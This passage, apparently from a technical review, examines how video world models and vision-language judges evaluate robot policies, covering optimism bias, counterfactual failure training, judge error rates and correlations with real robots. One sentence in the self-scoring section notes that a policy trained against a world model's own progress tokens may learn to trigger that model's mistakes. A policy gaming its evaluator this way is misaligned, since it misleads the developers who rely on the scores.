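The paper checks the judge against human annotations of a reported 906 videos and 16,704 decisions, although an appendix lists 11,495 decisions, which matches its own breakdown by level. The judge agreed with people about optimism bias in 87.8% of 294 clear-cut cases. But it identified only a third of the biased videos from Happy Horse, so that model's score of 56.4 is probably too high. A small pilot study with human raters does not settle this, because it reports Happy Horse's bias rate as 35.7% in a table and 62.1% in the accompanying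 text.

### Real successes shown as failures

A model trained on successful demonstrations can still predict failure. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) includes examples from a world model fine-tuned only on successful recordings from the BRIDGE dataset. The model still generated believable failures, such as a gripper stopping short of its target or drifting away after contact. These are selected examples with no reported failure rate, but they show that the action can influence the prediction more than the scene does. MiraBench's examples also include Happy Horse ignoring one altered instruction and correctly showing failure for another.

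Some evaluators underestimate real success, including the one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* and, for familiar actions, the one that Quevedo and colleagues built. This can happen when the world model generates an object incorrectly. *RoboWorld* describes a policy that picks up the right object, but the object vanishes from the simulation before the policy can put it down. A judge that answers yes or no then records a failure, although the policy did nothing wrong. Blur could have a similar effect if the policy can no longer locate the object or the judge cannot tell where it ended up.

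These errors raise c in the formula for the predicted rate. They can cancel the effect of optimism on the average score, but they make the compression worse, because the slope is 1 − b − c. With b and c both at 0.2, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time scores 50%, an 80% policy scores 68%, and a 20% policy scores 32%. The gap between the last two falls from 60 points to 36, the same as with b = 0.4 and no false failures. The average over the three policies is still 50%, so checking only the average would not reveal the errors.

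## Training models to predict failure

Adding videos of failure to a training set that mostly shows success may reduce optimism bias only by lowering every prediction. Suppose a predictor learns from 90 successful attempts and then gets 60 failed ones, each from a different starting scene. If it ignores the actions and cannot tell the scenes apart, its best estimate of the chance of success falls from 100% to 60%, for good and bad actions alike. If it can tell the scenes apart, it can memorise which ones ended badly. Either way, it does not have to learn what a different action would have done.

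### Success and failure from the same scene

A success and a failure that start from the same scene rule out both shortcuts. Xu and colleagues prove this for a predictor that gives each attempt a score f and predicts success with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Under the standard log loss, its total loss on the two attempts is at least

2·log(1 + e^(−Δ/2))

where Δ is the successful attempt's score minus the failed one's. A predictor that ignores the actions has Δ = 0, so its loss cannot go below 2·log 2 ≈ 1.39, however pessimistic it becomes. With Δ = 4 the minimum is about 0.25. World models train on other objectives, so this is a reason to collect such pairs and not a guarantee that they will work.

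Their method, CureWM, makes the pairs from demonstrations that already exist.

1. Take a successful demonstration and find when the robot approaches, grasps, carries and places the object.
2. Choose one of MiraBench's six types of change, such as a weak grip or an early release. Keep every action up to a chosen moment and alter the later ones, at several levels of severity.
3. Run each altered sequence from the original starting scene, in a simulator or on the robot, and record whether it succeeds. Drop any type of change whose failure rate does not hold steady or rise with severity.
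4. Fine-tune the whole model on its original data, the new failures and the altered attempts that still succeeded. The training objective stays the same.

Step 3 matters because many altered attempts succeed. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered attempt as a failure, the model's optimism about its training failures was 10.3%, compared with 16.9% with correct labels. But it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147 out of 1, so it had mostly learned to predict failure.

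### Results in simulation

Xu and colleagues first applied CureWM to Cosmos Policy. They altered 27 demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, which gave them 242 failures and 580 successes to train on. They tested on altered versions of other LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, of which 484 failed and 1,196 succeeded. For comparison, they trained a baseline model for the same number of steps on the original data alone.

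Optimism is again the share of failures to which the model gives a value above 0.5, and false alarms are the share of successes with a value of 0.5 or less. Both depend on the cut-off, unlike AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two successes have values of 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures have 0.7 and 0.2, the success has the higher value in three of the four pairs, and AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four values would cut optimism from 50% to zero and raise false alarms from zero to 100%, but AUROC would still be 0.75.

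Each cell shows the baseline, then CureWM.

| Task set | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.55% → 30.17% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.03% → 47.68% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.85% → 37.41% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.51% → 2.51% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On the Goal tasks, the model learned to separate failures from successes. Its average value fell from 0.602 to 0.300 for failures, but only from 0.605 to 0.582 for the matching successes. About 70% of the extra false alarms came from one type of change, wrist tilt, where the false-alarm rate rose from 35% to 68%. AUROC increased sharply for weak grip, early release and wrist tilt, but stayed near chance when the arms shook during contact.

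The 30.17% figure comes from the best of four training runs. The other three had optimism of 38% to 43%, still far below the baseline.

A bigger problem for policy evaluation is that Cosmos Policy's generated video, which a judge watches, improved much less than the value output reported in the table. On 231 of the Goal failures, value optimism fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share of generated images that looked more like success than failure fell from 55.8% to 45.0%.

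### Altered demonstrations and policy failures

Altering demonstrations takes some work, and an alternative is to collect the failures that a policy makes anyway. Cosmos Policy's original training data already contained 300 of these, but repeating them more often left optimism at 78.3%. Xu and colleagues then collected new policy failures and compared 140 of them with 140 altered demonstrations that had failed. They kept the number of failures per task, the number of training steps and the 580 successful altered attempts the same for both sets.

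| Failures added | Average value, successes | Average value, failures | Gap | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| From the policy | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| From altered demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

The policy failures lowered the values of good and bad actions almost equally. Measuring only optimism would therefore have shown an improvement, even though the gap between good and bad actions barely changed.

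But the test is biased towards the altered demonstrations, because all 484 test failures come from the same six types of change. It doesn't test whether a model can recognise the failures that policies really make, which a policy evaluator has to do. The two sets also differ in when the failures happen and how varied they are, so the shared starting actions may not explain the whole gap. Policy failures may be more useful in a model with a different design. *FACT* (2026) uses failed rollouts to train predictions of both video and task progress, and reports fewer false successes when the actions are bad.

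### Tests on a robot arm

Xu and colleagues also applied CureWM to Ctrl-World, on the real-robot cup task where Ctrl-World had shown optimism bias. The training set had 90 failed altered attempts, 24 successful ones and 31 ordinary successes. The baseline trained for just as long on only the 31 ordinary successes.

Ctrl-World has no value output, so the researchers again checked whether each generated ending was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. This check measures the distance between compressed images (latents) instead of using human judgment, and it requires recordings of both outcomes. Across two tests with 15 failing sequences each, 27 of the baseline's 30 videos ended closer to the recorded success, compared with 10 of CureWM's.

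The human raters, who did not know which model had made each video, judged by majority vote that none of CureWM's videos for the first 15 failing sequences showed success, down from eight before this training. Six still counted as successes by the latent measure. For five sequences that really succeeded, the raters judged that all five CureWM videos showed success, so the model wasn't just generating failures. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small and the raters did not see the baseline's videos.

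### Simulated grasps and random noise

Failures are easier to produce in a physics simulator. Zhao and colleagues shifted, rotated and mistimed simulated grasps to make a dataset of about 62,000 attempts. They fine-tuned world models on segments of these attempts, nearly half of them from failures, and added training losses that focus on contact regions and points on object surfaces. Cosmos3 Nano's error in object position fell by 28%, and by 35% for objects that were not in the fine-tuning data. Most of the improvement came from the data, which reduced the error by 25% without the extra losses.

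The most relevant test uses 100 pairs of attempts that start from the same image but follow different actions. It measures the squared error in the predicted difference between the two videos in each pair. Before the new training, Cosmos3 Nano had a higher error than a baseline that repeats the first frame and so predicts no difference. After the training, its error was 43% lower.

Models still need successful examples in their training data. When half of the training examples were grasps that closed without securing the object, error on that kind of failure fell by 18% compared with training only on successful holds, but error on securely held objects rose by 3%. The method also doesn't suit every model, as it raised DreamDojo's error in object position by about a fifth. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the method improves the ranking of policies.

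*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) gets the variation from random noise instead. A policy trained on free play controls the robot, and a program adds noise to its actions and records how much. No scene has to occur twice, because if a stronger push tends to move objects further, that pattern will show up across thousands of different scenes. An extra training loss, AFFECT, penalises the model when its generated videos have a different pattern. In the simplest case, where the visible change is β times the noise in real video and β̂ times the noise in generated video, the loss is proportional to (β − β̂)². A model that ignores the action has β̂ = 0, so its loss is proportional to β², the same as for a model that overreacts with β̂ = 2β.

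With this loss, the correlation between DreamDojo's success rates and a real robot's rose from 0.468 to 0.790. The comparison model trained on the same noisy data, so the gain comes from the loss, not the noise alone. Each robot's test used only four checkpoints and two tasks, with 12 episodes each, so each correlation is imprecise, but the correlation rose in all six combinations of world model and robot.

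### Rewarding plausible outcomes

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains a video model on recorded attempts. The second stage, which the paper calls counterfactual post-training, uses altered actions that the robot never took.

1. Take a recorded attempt and move or rotate the gripper's final position. A program calculates a new path to it from the same start and discards any path that the arm could not follow.
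2. Generate several videos of the new actions.
3. Score each video with a reward model, which estimates the probability of visible defects in the robot, the objects and the contact between them. A block that rises beside an empty gripper is one such defect.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the videos with fewer defects more likely. For the original actions, a video also earns reward for resembling the real recording.

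The reward model is a vision-language model trained on a collection of 44,900 videos in which people had marked defects. On held-out videos, it matched human judgments of contact defects 83% of the time.

A plausible video can still be wrong. If a gripper barely catches the edge of a block, the grasp might hold or the block might slip, and a clean video of either outcome would score well. CureWM's training data, by contrast, includes the real outcome. The reward model also scores only the video, without access to the actions, so the model being trained might earn reward by generating as little motion as possible. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly static scenes when a plausibility reward was used alone. DreamTrue seems to have avoided this, since its arm followed altered actions about as closely after post-training as before.

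Three people checked videos generated from 160 altered action sequences. Post-training cut the share of the model's videos with contact defects from 48.12% to 6.25%. The share for GE-Sim 2.0, which did not have this training, was 7.5%.

Li, Li and colleagues also checked success rates in RoboTwin 2.0, a physics simulator. Four VLAs attempted three two-armed tasks, such as handing over a block, each in an easy and a hard version. This gave 240 action trajectories, ten for each combination of task, policy and difficulty. The world models replayed the trajectories, and people judged the resulting videos.

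| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average bias | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |
| Spearman correlation | 0.850 | 0.937 |
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |

DreamTrue's bias is only +0.42 points because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures almost cancel. It still got 23 of the 240 outcomes wrong. That is clearly fewer than Ctrl-World's 39, but the two are different models, and the test did not include DreamTrue before its post-training. DreamTrue was also trained on other episodes from RoboTwin 2.0. The improvement could therefore come partly from better data or more accurate camera calibration. The test also used open-loop replay, so no policy had to react to a generated frame.

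### Executed trials and new tasks

CureWM took 810 runs to collect 242 simulated failures, or about three runs per failure. Collecting policy failures was much slower because Cosmos Policy rarely fails on these tasks, and 8,000 episodes produced only 238 failures. On the real arm, the first round of the cup task took 40 demonstrations and 140 altered runs, which is nine hours of robot time at three minutes per run. DreamTrue's post-training needed no new robot runs, but people had to label the videos. At 30 seconds per video, labeling would take about 370 hours.

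Labelling could take less effort than CureWM if the reward model works on new tasks, because it would be done only once, while CureWM may need new runs for every task. Training on cup failures did not help the model predict failures when the arm picked up a cube, whereas training on cube failures helped a little. In RoboCasa, another simulator, altered grasping attempts raised AUROC on drawer and door tasks only from 0.634 to 0.674. Adding altered drawer and door attempts raised it to 0.839. The improvement on LIBERO's Spatial and Object tasks is the best evidence of transfer, but the model had trained on ordinary demonstrations of those tasks.

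There is less evidence for DreamTrue on new tasks. Li, Li and colleagues show videos of unfamiliar scenes and of a robot that was not in the training data, but report no success rates for either. Neither method has been tested on whether it improves the ranking of policies on a task that the world model has never seen, which is the test that matters most to a developer.

World models may need some new data from each setting. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) traces false predictions, including predicted futures that don't reflect the action, to situations that the training data barely covers. Hansen and Wang adapted a model to unfamiliar simulated environments with as few as 50 new trajectories each. They chose what to collect using signals of where the model was likely to be wrong.

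## Deciding whether a generated rollout succeeded

A video model has no object coordinates to check, so a judge has to work out from the pixels whether, for example, the red block is in the bowl. The judge can be a person, a vision-language model or the world model itself.

The judge also has to decide whether the block could physically have reached the bowl the way the video shows. If the block floats up beside an empty gripper and lands in the bowl, the task looks complete, but the policy did not complete it. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) treats task completion and physical plausibility as separate judgments, the first about the policy and the second about the world model.

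### People and yes-or-no questions

According to *No Free Checker*, a person scores every generated rollout in the Veo tests. People can notice when an object appears from nowhere, but watching every rollout takes them a long time. The 4,186 rollouts in *RoboWorld*, for example, contain almost 35 hours of video.

The easiest way to decide automatically whether a rollout succeeded is to ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question. WorldGym (Quevedo et al.) gives GPT-4o the instruction and a selection of generated frames, and asks whether the robot completed the task. WorldEval (Li, Zhu et al.) gives Gemini 2.0 the video and asks, for example, whether the apple is on the plate. This works for any task that someone can describe, but asking only where the apple ended up doesn't check how it got there.

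*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* describes a stricter prompt that tells Gemini 3.1 Pro to penalise objects that move when the gripper is only nearby, objects that coast to the goal after the gripper pulls away, and goal states that appear after a jump between frames. The judge receives all 81 frames and must state what caused the outcome before giving a verdict. Many judges receive far fewer frames, so they can miss a brief jump.

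A strict judge can also undercount the policy's successes. If the block jumps the last three centimetres into the bowl, the judge records a failure, even though the policy might well have placed it there on a real robot. Other errors can't be seen in the video. If the fingers hide the block and the model wrongly predicts that they have caught it, every later frame can look normal, and even a careful person will count a success.

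### Partial credit

*RoboWorld* replaces the yes-or-no question with a score from 0 to 5, which GPT-4o assigns using written rules.

- 5: the robot completes the task.
- 4: the robot handles the right object but does not finish, or the world model fails while the robot is handling it.
- 3: the world model fails as the robot first touches the object.
- 2: the robot moves close to the object.
- 1: the world model fails while the robot is approaching the object.
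- 0: anything else.

The judge measures progress from the two fixed cameras and uses the wrist view only to spot world-model errors. A policy that picks up the right object just before it vanishes therefore gets a 4 instead of being marked a failure. But a policy that drops the object by its own mistake also gets a 4. If the object vanishes at first contact, the policy gets a 3, regardless of what it would have done next. GPT-4o scores the two halves of each rollout separately, and the higher score counts. If the first half shows success, the program skips the second, so it would miss the robot knocking over a bowl later.

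*RoboWorld* compares these scores with a real-robot leaderboard of eight policies. The rank correlation was 0.970 with the 0–5 scores, 0.922 with plain success rates and 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist view to decide success. With eight policies, swapping two adjacent policies lowers a perfect rank correlation by 0.024, so the advantage of the 0–5 scores over plain success rates equals about two such swaps.

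### Comparing two policies' videos

A judge can instead watch two policies attempt the same task from the same first frame and pick the better attempt. RoboArena, the source of that leaderboard, runs double-blind comparisons of this kind on real robots, covering 600 episodes and seven policies at seven institutions (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, *FailBench*, 2026). *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses Robometer, a vision-language model trained partly on such comparisons.

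Comparing two policies' attempts can be informative even when both fail, for example if one policy gets the block to the rim of the bowl and the other never reaches the block. A lenient judge is also likely to be lenient to both, so its leniency should affect the comparison less. But comparisons only rank the policies and don't measure their success rates, so a policy can win nine comparisons out of ten while failing most of its attempts. The worse policy can also win if the block sticks to its gripper in the generated video but not to the other policy's.

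### How often judges are wrong

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge. Its true positive rate is the share of successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of failures that it calls successes. In 2025, Quevedo and colleagues measured both for GPT-4o on recordings with known outcomes. The true positive rate was 95% on simulated LIBERO tasks and 81% on real recordings from the RT-1 robot dataset. They describe the false positive rate as very low. For RT-1 it works out at about 3%, given the balanced accuracy of 0.89 that Navasardyan and colleagues quote. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes and failures that the judge gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.)

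Later tests have been less favourable. FailBench has 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them from real robots, and three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 judges tested, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. That model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Some of the 13 models were trained specifically to judge robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created extra failure examples for training by pairing successful videos with different instructions or cutting the videos short. They tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot episodes, each with a human-verified progress score from 1 to 5. Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 averaged 0.81, but its error ranged from 0.28 on one collection of episodes to 1.37 on another.

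The table shows balanced accuracy on some of FailBench's collections.

| Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | RoboReward 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged errors on a real arm | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| RoboArena policies | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Policies in the SIMPLER simulator | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Assembling small parts | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Average of 13 collections | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

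RoboReward 8B did worse than the general-purpose model it was trained from, which averaged 0.675. Part of the reason may be that a video that stops early looks different from one in which the gripper closes on nothing. FailBench also requires a yes-or-no answer, while RoboReward learned a five-point scale.

Judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, and close to chance when it depended on contact. In one failed attempt to pick up grapes, the grapes appear to be in the gripper from the first camera, but the other two cameras show them still on the table. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, received all three views and labeled the attempt a success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the model's reasoning for only a small share of its errors and concluded that it tends to default to success unless it can prove failure.

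*VLAW* (2026) reports the same leniency in a smaller model. To reduce it, the paper counts an attempt as a success only when the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A higher threshold will usually also reject more real successes.

Cropping the video to the region that shows the outcome helps a little. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but turning 160 correct ones wrong.

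World-model developers often check their judges on small sets of real video. Wu and Gao tested GPT-5 on 50 successes and 50 failures, and it matched the human label on 78 of the 100. They report a correlation of 0.58 between verdicts and labels, which implies that 17 or 18 of the 22 mistakes were of the same type, but the correlation would be the same whether the judge was too lenient or too harsh. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* used 48 real episodes, half of them failures. A judge that labeled all 24 failures correctly could still have a false positive rate of nearly 12%.

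Agreement between judges can't replace such checks, because judges can make the same errors. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three vision-language models rate its rollouts and kept the two that agreed most. In FailBench, the two judges with the most similar errors both answered "failure" to almost everything.

### Correcting a success rate

Suppose a share R of the rollouts succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. Its errors distort the success rate in the same way as a world model's false successes and false failures:

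measured rate = Rt + (1 − R)f = f + (t − f)R

If a judge labels 90% of successful rollouts (t = 0.9) and 10% of failed ones (f = 0.1) as successes, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 74%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. The score rises with the true success rate at a slope of t − f, which equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the slope is 0.54, and the same 60-point gap would shrink to about 32 points.

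If t and f are known, the formula can be inverted:

R = (measured rate − f)/(t − f)

This turns 26% back into 20%, but dividing by 0.54 makes the standard error 1.85 times as large, so it takes about 3.4 times as many rollouts to recover the original precision. The error rates are uncertain too. If the estimate f = 0.1 comes from 24 failures, its standard error is 0.06. That adds about six points of uncertainty to the weaker policy's corrected rate, which extra rollouts do not reduce.

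The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every policy. But near misses can fool a judge more often than attempts that stop early, just as they can fool a world model, so f can differ between policies. If two policies each succeed half the time, and t is 0.9 for both but f is 0.05 for one and 0.4 for the other, they score 47.5% and 65%. Correcting both scores with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 widens the false gap from 17.5 points to about 22. A shared correction can't change the order of two policies, because it only stretches and shifts the scores.

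Judges' errors do vary between policies. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked vision-language models to classify the outcomes of 200 rollouts from each of three VLAs. Gemini 3.1 was right 63% of the time for one VLA and 44% for another. When the gripper had touched nothing, it reported contact more than half the time. (Classifying why an attempt failed is harder than answering yes or no, so these percentages are not comparable with FailBench's.)

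Error rates measured on real video may not hold for generated video either. If blur raises the false-positive rate f from 0.1 to 0.25, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time scores 38%, and correcting with the old f still gives 35%. It is safer to have people label a sample of generated rollouts from every policy under test.

Even correcting the judge's errors perfectly recovers only the success rate shown in the videos, which can differ from the robot's actual success rate. In WorldGym's tests on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA succeeded 72% of the time in the simulator and 56% in the world model. A judge that recognises 95% of successes and makes no false positives would lower a 72% success rate only to 68%. If the judge was that accurate on generated video, most of the 16-point gap came from the world model.

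### World models that score themselves

In *dWorldEval*, the world model itself judges whether a rollout succeeded. With each new image, it predicts a progress token from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In a task like putting an object in a basket, 0.4 means the robot has lifted the object and 1.0 means it has put the object down in the right place. The rollout counts as a success only if the last token is 1.0. The model learned these scores from labels by another vision-language model, SEED-1.5VL, which was given scoring rules and a few examples.

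Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the tokens with human grades for checkpoints of one policy on LIBERO. The success rates from the tokens were close to those from people who graded the final generated image and to those in the simulator, and they followed dips at later checkpoints. This is good evidence that the tokens usually match the images. However, SEED-1.5VL had to score each training frame without using earlier ones, so a block in the bowl would get 1.0 even if it had jumped there. People who see only the final image would miss the jump too.

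A separate judge can sometimes catch the world model's mistakes. Suppose a model shows 40 out of 100 failed grasps as successes, and half of those 40 videos contain something visibly impossible. A strict separate judge could reject up to 20 of them. The progress token will probably indicate success for most of the 40, because it comes from the same network that has just predicted a block in the bowl, using the same images, instruction and actions. A policy trained to earn high scores from such a model may also learn to trigger these mistakes.

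The token and the video can also disagree. When Li, Zhou and colleagues removed the model's memory, the images drifted so much that the researchers stopped trusting the token and judged the images instead. In Cosmos Policy, training on failures improved the predicted value far more than the video. The test in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), whose world model also predicts its own reward, is therefore useful because it checks separately whether the final frames show the real outcome and whether the predicted reward matches it. Both checks matter because the policy acts on the images, so a wrong image can mislead it even when the predicted reward is correct.

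## Developers' tests against real robots

Errors by the world model and the judge both affect the predicted success rate, so the most direct check of an evaluator is to compare its predictions with results from a real robot. Several developers have done this, and most report strong agreement.

The table lists the main tests, some of which are closed-loop while others replay actions recorded on the robot. HF-WM is a world model that Tu and colleagues trained on recordings of robots and human hands.

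| System | Policies | Test material | Procedure | Judge | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo (Robotics) | 8 | 80 scene–instruction pairs | Closed loop | People | Accurate ranking, but rates too low |
| Veo (Robotics), edited scenes | 1 | Four kinds of change | Closed loop | People | r = 0.86, MMRV = 0.06 |
| RoboWorld | 8 | 4,186 rollouts | Closed loop | GPT-4o | r = 0.989 |
| WorldEval | 4 | Three tasks, 40 rollouts per task | Replay | Gemini 2.0 | r = 0.942, MMRV = 0.044 |
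| OSCAR | 7 | 65 sessions | Replay | GPT-5 | r = 0.852 |
| HF-WM | 6 | 90 sessions | Replay | GPT-5 | r = 0.983, MMRV = 0.002 |

### Veo: eight checkpoints and edited scenes

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* tests eight versions of one VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The 80 scene–instruction pairs vary the object positions, clutter and backdrop. Some instructions are reworded, misspelled or in Spanish. The team ran the policies on the robot and in the video model from matching first frames, and the video model's predicted ranking was accurate. With 80 attempts per policy, a real success rate has a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points, so the robot trials could not reliably rank two versions only a few points apart.

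The team used edited scenes to test what makes a given policy fail. An image generator added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up, and the team then built the same scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the video model predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the new objects the most. The real results broadly matched this order, but an MMRV of 0.06 means the model put at least one pair of changes in the wrong order. If it was only one pair, their real success rates differed by about 12 points.

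Altogether, the robot trials for both tests numbered more than 1,600.

### RoboWorld: the largest closed-loop test

*RoboWorld* runs eight publicly available policies from the RoboArena leaderboard, starting from the first frames of real RoboArena attempts. Each policy gets about 520 rollouts of 30 seconds. The conference abstract by Jeon and colleagues reports the same correlations from 4,188 rollouts instead of 4,186, but it almost certainly describes the same experiment, so it adds no separate evidence.

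The correlation between RoboWorld's scores and the RoboArena leaderboard rose as RoboWorld ran more trials, and reached 0.989. RoboArena's ratings come from comparisons between policies, while RoboWorld's scores measure progress from 0 to 5. The correlation is therefore strong evidence that RoboWorld ranks these policies well, but it cannot show whether a predicted success rate is accurate.

*RoboWorld* also used an image editor to move 175 of the starting scenes to places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room, which gave 746 usable first frames. Scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. The paper takes this as a sign that the evaluator could test policies for places where real trials are impractical. But the leaderboard has no trials from a mine or a spacecraft, so it can't be used to check the predictions for those places. The result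 does show that the policies rank in nearly the same order in the edited scenes as on the leaderboard. If good policies tend to be good everywhere, the correlation across policies can be high even when the predictions for a particular scene are wrong.

### WorldGym: familiar and unfamiliar actions

In 2025, Quevedo and colleagues compared their first version of WorldGym with the LIBERO simulator rather than a real robot. OpenVLA succeeded on 91%, 72%, 56% and 47% of attempts at four sets of tasks in the simulator, and on 69%, 56%, 28% and 16% in the world model. The world model had trained on rollouts of OpenVLA. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, which made its movements unlike those in the training data. At three increasing levels of noise, it succeeded on 9%, 6% and 0% of attempts in the simulator, and on 50%, 28% and 12% in the world model.

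Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model ranked the three noisy policies correctly, but the ranking is much worse when the original policy is included. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the original OpenVLA succeeded 67% of the time in the simulator but only 42% in the world model. That is below the 50% world-model score of a noisy version that succeeded only 9% of the time in the simulator. Over all four versions, MMRV would be 0.29. The gap between 42% and 50% is within the margin of error, but an evaluator should easily distinguish a 67% policy from a 9% one.

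*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) then evaluated policies for real robots, using only the first frames of real attempts. It reports that success rates in the world model correlate highly with those on the robots, and that different policy versions, sizes and checkpoints rank in the same order in both. This is better evidence for ordinary use, since few developers add random noise to their policies. It is an easier test, though, if the policies were trained on recordings like those used to train the world model. The Gemini Robotics Team says that WorldGym and Ctrl-World, another closed-loop evaluator, both give useful predictions of real performance on tasks like those in training.

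### Failures that happen before contact

These evaluators rank policies well even though world models predict contact poorly, perhaps partly because many policies fail before contact matters. In one RoboArena task, the policy PaliGemma Fast reached for the wrong object both on the robot and in RoboWorld's video. Many of the best policy's failures in the Veo tests with new objects were also of this kind. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana. In WorldGym, VLAs had trouble telling objects apart by shape.

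A policy can use the first image, which is real, to choose which object to reach for. The world model then only has to predict the arm's motion, which it does fairly well. If policies differ mainly in how well they follow instructions, the world model can rank them correctly even while getting many grasps wrong. It may do much worse at ranking two policies that always pick the right object but differ in how firmly they hold it.

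### Replay tests

WorldEval compared four policies: Diffusion Policy, OpenVLA, DexVLA and π0. Li, Zhu and colleagues report correlations of 0.958 for placing a cup, 0.887 for striking a block with a hammer and 0.980 for passing a block between hands, an average of 0.942. With only four policies, high correlations can easily arise by chance. If the real and predicted rates were unrelated and normally distributed, every value of r between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, so r would reach 0.887 about 6% of the time. Three high values are much harder to explain by chance, although they all come from the same four policies.

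The small number of policies also makes WorldEval's comparison of action inputs hard to interpret. The policies' latent actions gave r = 0.939, while one of the two alternatives, encoding actions as discrete codes, gave r = −0.862. Taken literally, the negative correlation means that better policies scored worse. In the same comparison, the MMRV for latent actions was 0.192, over four times the headline MMRV.

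WorldEval's ranking of checkpoints has a different problem. Li, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the video model on latent actions from each policy's final checkpoint. They note that undertrained checkpoints produce different latent actions, which make the video worse. At an early DexVLA checkpoint, image quality collapsed and the success rate was zero on all three tasks. That checkpoint may have done just as badly on the real robot, but a model that generates unusable video for any unfamiliar checkpoint would rank early checkpoints below late ones without predicting anything about how the robot would move.

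For OSCAR, Wu and Gao replayed 455 real attempts from RoboArena, taken from 65 sessions in which seven policies each attempted the same task once. They trained versions of the model with three kinds of action input. Pearson's r was 0.852 with drawn skeletons, 0.867 with action numbers compressed into a latent code, and 0.781 with a textured drawing of the whole arm.

GPT-5 also watched pairs of generated videos from the same session and chose the better attempt, 1,365 times in all. Wu and Gao turned these choices into a rating s for each policy with the Bradley–Terry model, which chooses the ratings that best fit

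P(policy i beats policy j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

They compared the resulting order with the leaderboard. Spearman correlation was 0.750 for skeletons, 0.643 for latent codes and 0.679 for textured drawings. They conclude that skeletons agree best with real results, which is true of the rankings but not of Pearson's r. With seven policies, the differences are too small to settle the question either way. (They calculated MMRV from ranks, on a scale from 0 to 6, so their value of 0.571 for skeletons is not comparable with the MMRVs in the table.)

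Tu and colleagues used HF-WM to replay 90 attempts by each of six RoboArena policies. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.41 percentage points on average. The small mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking errors, comes from a single predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90.

### What recorded actions give away

Recorded actions contain information about how the real attempt turned out. If a robot grasps the block, its arm carries the block to the bowl, opens the gripper and withdraws. If it misses, a good policy reaches down again. Someone watching only the arm could often guess the result. The drawn skeletons in OSCAR and HF-WM also include the state of the gripper. If that state is measured rather than taken from the command, fingers that stop four centimetres apart show that the gripper has caught something.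 A simple check would be to have the judge predict success from the skeleton alone and see how much of the correlation remains.

In a replay test, chance also affects the real and predicted success rates in the same way, because both come from the same attempts. Suppose instead that a policy's true success rate is 30%, and a developer runs it 90 times on the robot and 90 separate times in a perfect world model. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of √(2 · 0.3 · 0.7/90) = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points, so they will typically differ by about 5.5 points. HF-WM's average error of 2.41 points is less than half of that, which is possible because it was measured by replay. It does not mean that HF-WM would predict a new policy's success rate to within 2.41 points.

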